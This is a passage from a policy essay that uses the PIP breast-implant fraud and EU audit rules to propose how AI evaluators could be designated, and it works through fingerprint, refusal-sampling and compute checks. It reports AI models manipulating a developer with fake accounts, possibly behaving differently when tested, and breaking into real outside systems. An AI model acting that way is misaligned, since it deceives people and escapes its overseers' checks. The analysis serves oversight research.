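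Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, reported a similar result from Dutch nursing homes that received an unannounced inspection and later an announced one. The unannounced inspections did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave a better picture of residents' care and were less of a burden on the homes. Announced inspections were better for assessing how a home was organised. That seems true of manufacturers too, because an auditor needs the right people present to discuss a company's procedures.

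Klerks and colleagues found only three earlier studies that compared the two kinds of inspection. An Australian pilot study described by Ehlers and colleagues had the opposite result, suggesting that more organisations would fail if they had little time to prepare. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessments compulsory for all its hospitals, according to the study plan *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Short notice can mean 48 hours, which would have been plenty of time for PIP's staff to move the silicone.

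In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006. Ehlers and colleagues say that studies of hospital performance since then have not shown a clear effect. There is also little evidence that outside inspections of any kind improve health care. Cochrane's review *Can third-party inspections of whether healthcare organisations are fulfilling mandatory standards improve healthcare outcomes?* found only two studies and could not answer the question.

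None of these studies tested whether surprise visits catch deliberate fraud. The case for them in medical devices therefore rests mainly on PIP, where staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming. PIP is only one company, but others committing fraud would have the same reason to hide evidence before an announced audit.

### Industry's objections

Eucomed, a European trade association for device makers, welcomed the tighter controls in 2014 and counted unannounced audits among their results. Most complaints were about cost and practical problems.

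MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, pointed out that each visit would take at least two auditors for at least a day, and that the manufacturer would have to pay. Under the recommendation, the bill could also include the devices taken for testing, the tests themselves and the auditors' security. BSI replied that it was trying to make its fees predictable and affordable. The cost probably matters little to a company that sells tens of thousands of implants a year, but it could be a burden for a small company with one low-volume product. The MDR reduces the cost by setting a longer interval between visits and allowing visits to be combined.

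Notified bodies also had doubts, and most of those that answered a survey reported in Clinica's *EU has distance to go to make unannounced visits a success* thought the sector lacked the resources for unannounced audits. The estimate above suggests they could find enough working days, but experts on a particular type of device may have been much scarcer than auditors in general.

Some manufacturers told BSI, a notified body, that they could not keep it informed of their production schedules because they could not forecast more than two weeks ahead. BSI answered that it only needed to know about shutdowns and long breaks in making a particular device. This was a reasonable compromise, since most daily schedules would have been out of date.

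Suppliers had a better complaint, which was that a company making parts for many manufacturers could receive surprise visits from several notified bodies, perhaps on the same day. BSI said it would try to cover all its own clients in one visit, but confidentiality agreements prevented it from sharing information between clients, and it admitted it did not have a full solution. One inspection on behalf of several notified bodies would be cheaper and less disruptive, but the notified bodies would first need permission to share what they found.

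## Capacity, cost and the proposed revision of the regulation

The MDR made it harder to become a notified body and gave notified bodies far more work. Manufacturers needed MDR certificates for devices already on sale as well as new ones, with stronger clinical evidence for both. At the end of 2021, seven months after the MDR began to apply, only 25 bodies could issue these certificates. A year earlier, 49 bodies (not counting those in Turkey) had held designations under the old directives.

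### From few notified bodies to long queues

The counts of notified bodies below come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The figures for applications and certificates are running totals from the Commission's surveys, with updates from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

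| Year | Bodies designated under the MDR | Survey data up to | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| 2021 | 25 | April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| 2022 | 36 | March 2023 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| 2023 | 42 | February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| 2024 | 50 | February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| 2025 | 52 | February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between the last two columns includes more than applications awaiting a decision. By February 2026, 9,724 of the applications were for changes to existing MDR certificates, and only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones. Subtracting those first-time certificates from the roughly 23,200 new applications leaves about 13,500 that had not led to a certificate, because they were still open, refused or withdrawn. The real number could be higher, since one application can produce several certificates.

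A manufacturer first waits for a contract with the notified body. About 65% of applications led to a contract within two months, and about 6% took more than six months. The assessment takes much longer. For a quality system and product certificate together, 51% of notified bodies reported taking 13 to 18 months after signing the contract, and 41% reported taking longer. TÜV Rheinland certified the design of PIP's implants less than four months after it first looked at the technical file. The survey's results for medical devices do not cover fees.

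Manufacturers could sell a device on its old certificate only during a transitional period, so a long wait for a new certificate could force the device off the market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the MDR, describes the resulting risk of shortages. Some manufacturers also stopped making devices for small groups of patients because the likely sales didn't justify the cost of moving to the new rules.

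In March 2023 the EU responded with Regulation 2023/607, which extended the transitional period to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class and subject to conditions. The extension kept useful devices available, but it also lets some devices approved under the old directive stay on sale more than 17 years after AFSSAPS found PIP's unapproved silicone. The Commission now calls the repeated extensions a short-term solution that did not fix the underlying problems.

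### How much of the delay came from designation

Slow designation clearly caused part of the early shortage, but the number of notified bodies explains less of it than one might infer from the table. Team-NB's members issued 712 MDR certificates in 2021 and 4,270 in 2025, a sixfold rise. Membership only about doubled, from 21 to 41, so average output per member tripled, from about 34 certificates to about 104.

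If all 52 of today's notified bodies had worked at the 2021 rate that year, they would have issued about 1,800 certificates, while Team-NB's members alone received about 3,000 applications. This calculation somewhat understates the bodies' capacity, because one designated in the autumn could hardly finish an assessment by December. Still, more designations alone would probably not have prevented a queue.

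Incomplete applications were another cause. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, a check made before any review of the content. Notified bodies gave "application not complete" as a reason for refusing applications 131 times and their own lack of resources only 30 times. The most common reason, with 156 mentions, was that the device fell outside the body's designation. These refusals are partly a problem of designation, since a country can have several notified bodies but none designated to assess a particular implant.

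An earlier round of the survey, summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, found that files spent 58% of the process with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body, or about nine months and seven months of a 16-month assessment. The manufacturer's share includes time spent answering the notified body's questions, so not all of it was the manufacturer's fault.

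The clinical evidence rules made those questions harder to answer, and guidance came late. In April 2020, the Medical Device Coordination Group published its guide to the evidence needed for devices already on the market. That was three years after the EU adopted the MDR and a month before the regulation was originally due to apply, though the COVID-19 pandemic led to a year's delay. Until the guide was published, manufacturers who wanted to prepare early did not know exactly what evidence they would need.

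The Commission does not say how much each cause contributed, but its evaluation of the MDR stresses that the causes made one another worse. A shortage of notified bodies lengthened the queue, and weak clinical files then took up the time of the few assessors available. From these figures, I think the designation of notified bodies was the main cause in 2020 and 2021, and the evidence rules and incomplete files were the main causes after that.

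By 2025 the shortage of capacity had eased. Team-NB's members received about 5,000 applications that year, down from 6,400 in 2024, and notified bodies had cut staff because they had less work, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Waits were still long, but it was harder to argue that notified bodies lacked the people to audit properly.

### What the Commission proposed

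On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR and the related regulation on diagnostic tests. It estimated that the changes would save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). The total saving is about 2% of a European market worth roughly €170 billion. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, which would normally have weighed those savings against the risks.

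The table compares the main changes with the current rules. The audit details come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025).

| Subject | Now | Proposed | Would it reopen a gap PIP used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid for five years at most | Normally no expiry date, but periodic reviews | Hardly |
| Routine audits | Every 12 months | Every 24 months for manufacturers with good results and no safety concerns | Partly |
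| Place of audit | The manufacturer's premises | Remote audits allowed where justified | Partly |
| Surprise visits | At least every five years | Only in response to concerns, and possibly at short notice | Yes |
| Tests of devices at those visits | Compulsory | Optional | Yes |
| Material tests and quantity checks | Class III devices | Class III devices, except "well-established" ones | Probably not for breast implants |
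| Designation of notified bodies | The home country decides | The home country needs the agreement of the coordination group or the Commission | No |
| Outside experts in monitoring | Every five years | Every two years | No |

The Commission's proposal would tighten control of notified bodies but loosen the control those bodies have over manufacturers. PIP got away with its fraud mainly because of weaknesses in how notified bodies controlled manufacturers.

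#### Designation and monitoring

A joint team led by a Commission expert would assess each applicant from the start, instead of waiting for the national authority to write a report first. The fixed time limits would total 245 days, six more than now, but they would cover steps that currently have no limit, such as the review of an applicant's corrective plan. The team could also reject an applicant that clearly could not qualify before visiting it.

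A government could no longer designate a notified body that the coordination group considered unfit, unless the Commission agreed with the government. This would close the largest remaining gap in designation.

The proposed revision would have outside experts join the yearly assessment of each notified body at least once every two years, and would end the full reassessment every five years. This looks like an improvement overall, because a notified body that had become careless would face outside experts sooner. In the years without outside experts, however, the national authority would have to visit the body's premises only "where necessary". The notified bodies would pay for the monitoring.

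Three smaller changes could make notified bodies more lenient. A manufacturer could take a dispute with its notified body to the national authority. The authority would have to decide within 90 days and consider such disputes when monitoring the body. This would help a company facing unreasonable demands, but it might also make an auditor hesitate to ask for a supplier's sales records.

Notified bodies would also have to cut their fees by at least half for companies with fewer than ten employees and by a quarter for other small companies. PIP, with 120 employees, would have been too large for either discount. But a notified body that earns less from a client has less money for checks that aren't legally required.

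The third change would remove the requirement that a notified body's insurance cover cases where it has to withdraw certificates. This would make withdrawing a certificate riskier for the notified body.

### What the changes would mean for a company like PIP

The proposal would remove expiry dates from certificates, but notified bodies would still review new safety data periodically and could withdraw a certificate at any time. Expiry dates did not stop PIP. TÜV Rheinland renewed the company's certificates during the fraud and found nothing wrong, because a renewal mostly repeats the examination of the manufacturer's documents.

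Less frequent audits would matter more. PIP would probably have qualified for them, because TÜV Rheinland maintained PIP's certificate after every audit and the reported rupture rate looked normal until about 2008. Suppose an auditor compared gel purchases with production at every audit and always noticed a large gap. A fraud that started at a random time would go undetected for six months on average with yearly audits, and for a year with audits every two years. At the French court's figure of 20,000 implants for 2004, the extra six months would mean about 10,000 more implants with the wrong gel.

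A remote audit would also help a dishonest manufacturer, because the manufacturer could choose where to point the camera. It might work well enough for reviewing purchase records, but the auditor couldn't walk into the mixing room and read the labels on the drums.

#### Surprise visits only for cause

The proposed change to the rules on surprise visits is the most serious. A notified body would have to make one when data on incidents or on devices in use raised concerns, or when a regulator asked for it. The body could also give short notice instead of arriving unannounced.

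PIP gave little cause of this kind in the early years of the fraud. The first plausible trigger came in April 2007, four and a half years after it began, with the British complaint about late incident reports. The current rule would have required at least one surprise visit by about that time, even without a complaint.

The proposed wording is also narrower than the *Schmitt* test as French courts applied it to PIP's lack of gel purchases in 2004. Purchase records are not data on incidents or on devices in use, so the rule would not clearly require a surprise visit even if an auditor noticed that PIP had bought no gel. A court might still find a wider duty of care, but patients would again have to sue to establish it.

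Tests of devices would become optional at the visits that remained, as they were under the old directive.

#### The quantity check

For most class III devices, the Commission kept the most useful check for a case like PIP's, the comparison of materials with finished products.

The exception is for "well-established technology", which means devices with a simple and stable design, a long history on the market, well-known clinical performance and no past safety issues. Breast implants should fail the last condition, but the Commission could later change the definition or list devices that meet it, so the exception could grow. A good record is also a weak reason for an exception, because fraud can start at any time in a product that has one. PIP committed its fraud by putting the wrong silicone in an existing type of implant.

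### The case for relief and the case against it

Manufacturers argue that simpler rules would improve safety as well as save money. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), says that less administrative "noise" would make real safety signals easier to spot. This is plausible for much of the paperwork, because the time assessors spend on the files of low-risk devices leaves them less time for implants.

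MedTech Europe also lists annual audits among the safeguards that would remain, but the proposal would replace them with an audit every two years for manufacturers with a clean record.

Hospitals and their patients want relief for a different reason, which is to keep devices available. The Commission's evaluation found that the MDR had reduced the supply of some innovative and niche devices. For a patient with a rare disease and no alternative treatment, losing a device may be much more dangerous than the small chance that its maker is committing fraud. This is the best argument for simplification, but it supports cheaper certification for niche devices more than it supports fewer surprise visits to makers of breast implants.

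CED (2026), which represents European dentists, warned that the proposed change to certificates without an expiry date could lead to sudden interruptions in supply, because dentists would have no date to plan around.

Notified bodies have suggested a middle course. In April 2026, Team-NB (2026) proposed rewarding manufacturers for good compliance, in a response to which about 50 notified-body experts contributed. In June, it proposed adjusting how often routine audits, surprise visits and file reviews take place according to the level of risk. Whether this would catch another PIP depends on how risk is judged. A maker of breast implants would still get regular surprise visits if the danger of the device counted most, but PIP would have had fewer of them if the main factor had been the company's record.

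Patients and researchers contributed much less to the Commission's consultation than industry did. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions, or 61%. Academic and research institutions sent 31, non-governmental organisations 36 and consumer organisations one. Respondents of all kinds wanted to maintain safety standards, but the consultation took place before the Commission published its text, so they could not comment on the proposed audit rules.

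The PIP case is still a fairly strong argument for these groups. Patients are harmed when a fraud goes undetected, and health insurers may have to pay for the surgery. Neither shares directly in a manufacturer's savings when nobody visits its factory.

Dropping routine unannounced visits would also save little staff time. On the 2016 figures, visiting each certificate holder once every five years would take about 3% of notified bodies' staff time, or perhaps 9% with travel, preparation and reports. Limiting the visits to class III manufacturers would take even less time. The Commission could free up assessors by cutting repeated file reviews for lower-risk devices, as it also proposes, and keep unannounced visits where a substituted material could do the most harm.

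### Progress in Parliament and Council

The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree to the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, shows that governments broadly supported the proposal but had not agreed a common position. Several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. Some worried about the cost of sending outside experts to monitor notified bodies, and some feared that compulsory discounts could threaten the finances of smaller ones.

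In June, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would be held in December instead. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. As of early December 2026, the revision was not yet law, and the existing audit rules still applied.

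## What the case implies for designating AI evaluators

As of December 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models choose their own outside evaluators, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. No government has to approve the choice or check that the evaluator does its job.

### Who appoints AI evaluators

The EU comes closest to a designation system. Its AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies for some of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Articles 28 to 39, a national authority assesses and designates each body, and other member states and the Commission can object. The Commission can also suspend a designation if the national government fails to act. The act has no equivalent of the joint assessments that medical notified bodies undergo.

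Few AI systems will need a notified body. The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, but only the biometric systems on that list, such as facial recognition, can need one. Even the makers of biometric systems can assess their own systems if they follow harmonised standards in full. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

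Annex VII of the act gives these notified bodies a procedure that resembles the one PIP used. The maker chooses the notified body, which examines the quality system and the technical documentation and then audits the maker periodically. If the maker's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must run its own, which is an improvement on the 1993 directive. But tests at later audits are optional, and Annex VII does not require surprise visits.

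General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under different rules. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises their developers and can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should have independent external evaluators test those models, but the developers pick the evaluators. A developer can go without external evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones and found none, or if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

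In the United States, everything so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also makes AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord and set only broad requirements for the outside assessment.

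In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors will therefore start before the standards have to exist, and the standards will be the companies' own. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who checks a company against its own standards is doing roughly what TÜV Rheinland did at PIP.

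Congress is considering three major AI proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI backs another, the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

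For now, AI developers make their own arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it works with METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models), SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to several others. Governments also test some models, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order requesting a month's access to developers' advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

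### From PIP's failures to rules for evaluators

The fullest proposal for improving on this is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. They want auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and they define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can give. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

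PIP deceived its auditors, so on this scale no AI audit available today could rule out a similar case. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits. But the admission that current audits are weak is more credible because it is unflattering to those organisations.

A designating authority would not have to wait for level 4 to impose the rules in the table on evaluators, and on developers through their contracts with evaluators. The table separates what Brundage and colleagues recommend from what is only an inference from the PIP case.

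| What went wrong at PIP | Possible rule for AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier approved procedures and tested no implants | The evaluator tests the model together with its safeguards | Inference |
| The auditors gave notice | The evaluator has standing access and reports every refusal | Brundage and colleagues for deep access, inference for reporting refusals |
| The implants did not match the design dossier | An evaluation covers only registered versions and lapses when they change | Brundage and colleagues for lapsing, inference for the register |
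| Rupture reports did not reach the certifier | The evaluator can search incident records itself | Inference |
| PIP chose and paid the certifier | An independent pool pays, and the authority assigns evaluators | Brundage and colleagues for new payment models, inference for assignment |
| The certifier had no general duty to look for problems | The evaluator makes set checks and must act on listed warning signs | Inference |

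#### Testing the model as well as the paperwork

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR staff reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

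This was a better document review than PIP received, because the reviewers questioned the argument and published their doubts. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report from February and found that one of its conclusions lacked adequate support. Anthropic then planned to revise it. Reading a developer's documents carefully can therefore expose a weak argument, but it is much less likely to expose a false statement of fact. PIP's design dossier made a good argument, but it described a different gel from the one PIP used.

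A designating authority could require evaluators to test the model themselves, with the same safeguards that users get. The evaluator would state whether each conclusion rests on its own tests, on records it has checked or on the developer's word. To check compliance, the authority could pick a few of the evaluator's results and have a second evaluator repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

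#### Access without notice

Some AI evaluators already have more access than notified bodies do. Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training and talk to staff directly. If TÜV Rheinland had kept an auditor at PIP's factory, the staff would have had to hide the industrial silicone every day.

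But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the agreements let any company leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but a company with something to hide could have left without the public knowing.

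An authority could recognise an evaluation only if the contract guaranteed the evaluator standing access to the developer's models, records and staff. The evaluator would tell the authority within a few days if the developer refused a request or if the contract ended early. Officials could then compare the evaluator's log of requests with the developer's answers and interview the evaluator's staff in private.

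Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may come to identify with it. The Paris court thought TÜV Rheinland France had become too close to PIP through far less contact. The MDR's three-year limit for lead auditors would be a reasonable maximum for an embedded evaluator, and perhaps a generous one.

A month of government access before release could reveal, for example, that a new model is good at designing weapons. But the developer knows when the test will happen and supplies the model, so the test gives little assurance about what the developer runs six months later.

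#### The model that people actually use

Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, alongside its main model to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report, so this was not a fraud like PIP's. But an evaluator who tested the public version of Claude during those months would have found the filters working, just as a laboratory could have opened one of PIP's implants and found NuSil gel.

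Developers also run models they never sell. The same risk report covers an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. An evaluator who looks only at public products would miss such models, so METR asked the companies in its pilot for their most capable internal ones.

The developer could keep a register of every version in use, inside and outside the company, with the safeguards that apply to each group of users. An evaluation would cover only the combinations of version and safeguards that the evaluator had examined. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks and should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A five-year certificate like PIP's would make little sense for a product that changes this fast.

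#### Incident records

An AI developer usually holds the records of what its models have done, so an evaluator may never hear of incidents, just as TÜV Rheinland did not hear of the rupture reports.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a developer's own search can miss serious incidents. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic discovered this set only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

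This is good evidence for giving records to outsiders, because preparing to share them was enough to turn up something the company had overlooked. It also suggests that the evaluator should be able to search the raw records itself, since a developer can only hand over the incidents it knows about. Developers should also send serious incident reports to the evaluator and the authority at the same time, so that neither depends on the other to pass them on.

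An authority could check whether incident reports reach an evaluator by taking incidents it had heard about from users, journalists or other governments and finding out when the evaluator learned of each one. In the PIP case, this check would have shown within a day that the certifier had not received the rupture reports.

#### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet.

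Anthropic's published criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is Anthropic's largest customer for a major product, so it is hard to see how it passes the operational part of that test. Its size is some protection because it can afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but TÜV Rheinland could also have afforded to lose PIP's.

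Some evaluators depend on developers in other ways. AI companies have given METR access to their models and credits for using them, according to METR's home page. METR admits that needing good relations with companies affected how it designed its pilot. It was slow to object to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and few auditors are this candid. But a nonprofit that needs a developer's permission to do its work has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a certifier that needs its clients' fees.

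Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One way would be for developers to pay into a common fund. The authority would then choose an evaluator with the right skills and pay it from the fund. A developer could object to an evaluator, for example because the evaluator also worked for a competitor, but would have to give its reasons in writing. The authority could check the evaluator's accounts for other income from the developer.

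Assignment would weaken the link between leniency and future work, which the MDR left in place, but it would also make the authority's judgment matter more. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has helped build the field of AI safety. A government that disliked an evaluator's views could use the independence rules to exclude it. The criteria should therefore be public, and a rejected evaluator should be able to appeal.

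#### A duty to look and a duty to act

Under *Schmitt*, a notified body had to investigate only once it had evidence of a possible problem. AI evaluators do not have even that duty unless a contract creates it.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the point at which AI might be speeding up AI research dangerously. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. This finding would probably count as a warning sign. The White House Accord leaves the response to such findings to the company and its board.

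The public could not judge the finding properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted reports while boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text.

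An authority could write a list of warning signs, such as a crossed threshold, an unregistered model or a serious incident that the developer reported late. The evaluator would have to investigate each one by a deadline, tell the authority what it found and withdraw its conclusions if they no longer held. Officials could read the evaluator's file and ask what it had done about each sign. As with *Schmitt*, a duty to act only when warning signs appear would give evaluators little reason to look for problems, so the rules would also need routine checks that apply without any suspicion.

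### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells access to one model. An evaluator tested the model and its safeguards in January, and in June it wants to know whether people are still using what it tested. The figures here are hypothetical except those from Anthropic's contractor chats.

#### Confirming the model's identity

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. In January the evaluator runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. In June the evaluator picks 150 of the developer's servers at random, without notice, and takes the fingerprint of the model on each. If 2% of the servers run something else, the chance of catching at least one is

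1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

The evaluator has to take the fingerprints with its own software, or use chips that can sign a record of what they have loaded. If the developer's software reports them, it can report January's fingerprints even if the server is running a different model. PIP's batch records similarly listed NuSil's gel for implants filled with a different gel.

A different fingerprint does not prove bad faith, because developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and compression changes the fingerprint. The developer would register each compressed version, and the evaluator would decide whether it needed new tests.

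#### Sampling the service

The fingerprint covers the model's weights but not the filters around them. The evaluator also opens ordinary accounts, under names the developer will not recognise, and sends 1,000 requests the model should refuse. In January the model refused 98% of them. If nothing has changed, the June refusal rate should nearly always be within one percentage point of that.

Now suppose that 5% of requests go to a version with weaker safeguards, which refuses only half. The expected refusal rate is

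0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%.

If the true rate is 98%, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A fall of 2.4 points is more than five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The developer might close the evaluator's accounts for sending many dangerous requests. It would have to agree beforehand to protect the evaluator from penalties, without learning which accounts are the evaluator's. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, which would help.

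This check would not have found the problem with Anthropic's contractor chats, because the evaluator would have used ordinary customer accounts. The evaluator needs the developer's records to find such a problem.

#### Reconciling the records

The closest equivalent of PIP's gel is computing power, because a developer needs it to train and run models. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips. Over 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours, which the evaluator compares with the recorded uses.

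| Use in one month | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering users | 30 million |
| Registered training runs | 25 million |
| Smaller experiments | 9 million |
| Idle or under repair | 4 million |
| Unexplained | 4 million |

The unexplained hours are nearly 6% of the total. They might come from a logging error or from training an unregistered model. As with NuSil, the best confirmation comes from a company with separate records. If the developer rents its chips, the evaluator can ask the cloud provider how many hours it supplied.

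This balance would miss small changes. Extra training that alters how a finished model behaves might take 200,000 chip-hours, less than 0.3% of the month's total, and could easily go unnoticed among the experiments. But if the developer then put the altered model on its servers, the fingerprints would no longer match.

A second comparison is between the number of chats the servers handled and the number the safety filters logged. Suppose the servers handled 1,000 million chats in a month and the filters logged 988 million. The missing 12 million is about the monthly average for Anthropic's contractor chats, which totalled 133 million over eleven months. A material balance at PIP would have missed a gap of 1.2%, but computers can count every chat, so the evaluator should be able to detect a gap this small after allowing for failed requests and internal tests.

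#### Checking the evaluator

AI offers an easy way to tell a careful evaluator from a lazy one when neither has found anything. With the developer's agreement, the authority could test whether an evaluator does the checks it describes by planting an error, such as an unregistered but harmless version of the model on 3% of the servers, and seeing whether the evaluator reports it. METR has already tested a developer in a similar way, by attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and looking for weaknesses in those systems.

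### Where the comparison with PIP is weaker

PIP's managers lied for years. The known failures at AI companies in these examples look more like mistakes, and Anthropic reported its missing filters and missed transcripts itself. AI evaluators should still look for fraud as well as errors, because developers have a lot to gain from releasing a model early, and it would be risky to design a system that works only while they are honest. The same checks find both, so comparing the number of chats with the filter records will show a gap whether somebody forgot to switch the filters on or decided not to.

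#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an implant, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. During an evaluation, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

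The most serious problem with the analogy is that an evaluator can surprise the developer's staff and still send the model a request that looks like a test. Using real requests from ordinary users and studying records of the model's behavior outside evaluations should help, but neither is certain to work. The worked example can therefore establish that people are using the tested model, but not that the model behaves as it did in the tests.

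#### Unsettled methods

A laboratory could identify PIP's gel, but no comparable test tells an evaluator that a model is safe. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

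An authority designating evaluators today therefore could not hold them to a detailed standard for judging danger. It could still require them to establish facts such as which model they tested, which records they saw and who paid them. These facts are easier to settle than whether a model is dangerous, and most of TÜV Rheinland's failures were failures to establish facts of this kind.

An official designation might also make the public trust an evaluation more than its methods justify. A statement of what the evaluator checked, and at what level of assurance, would be safer than a mark like the CE mark, which looks the same on every product.

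#### Few developers

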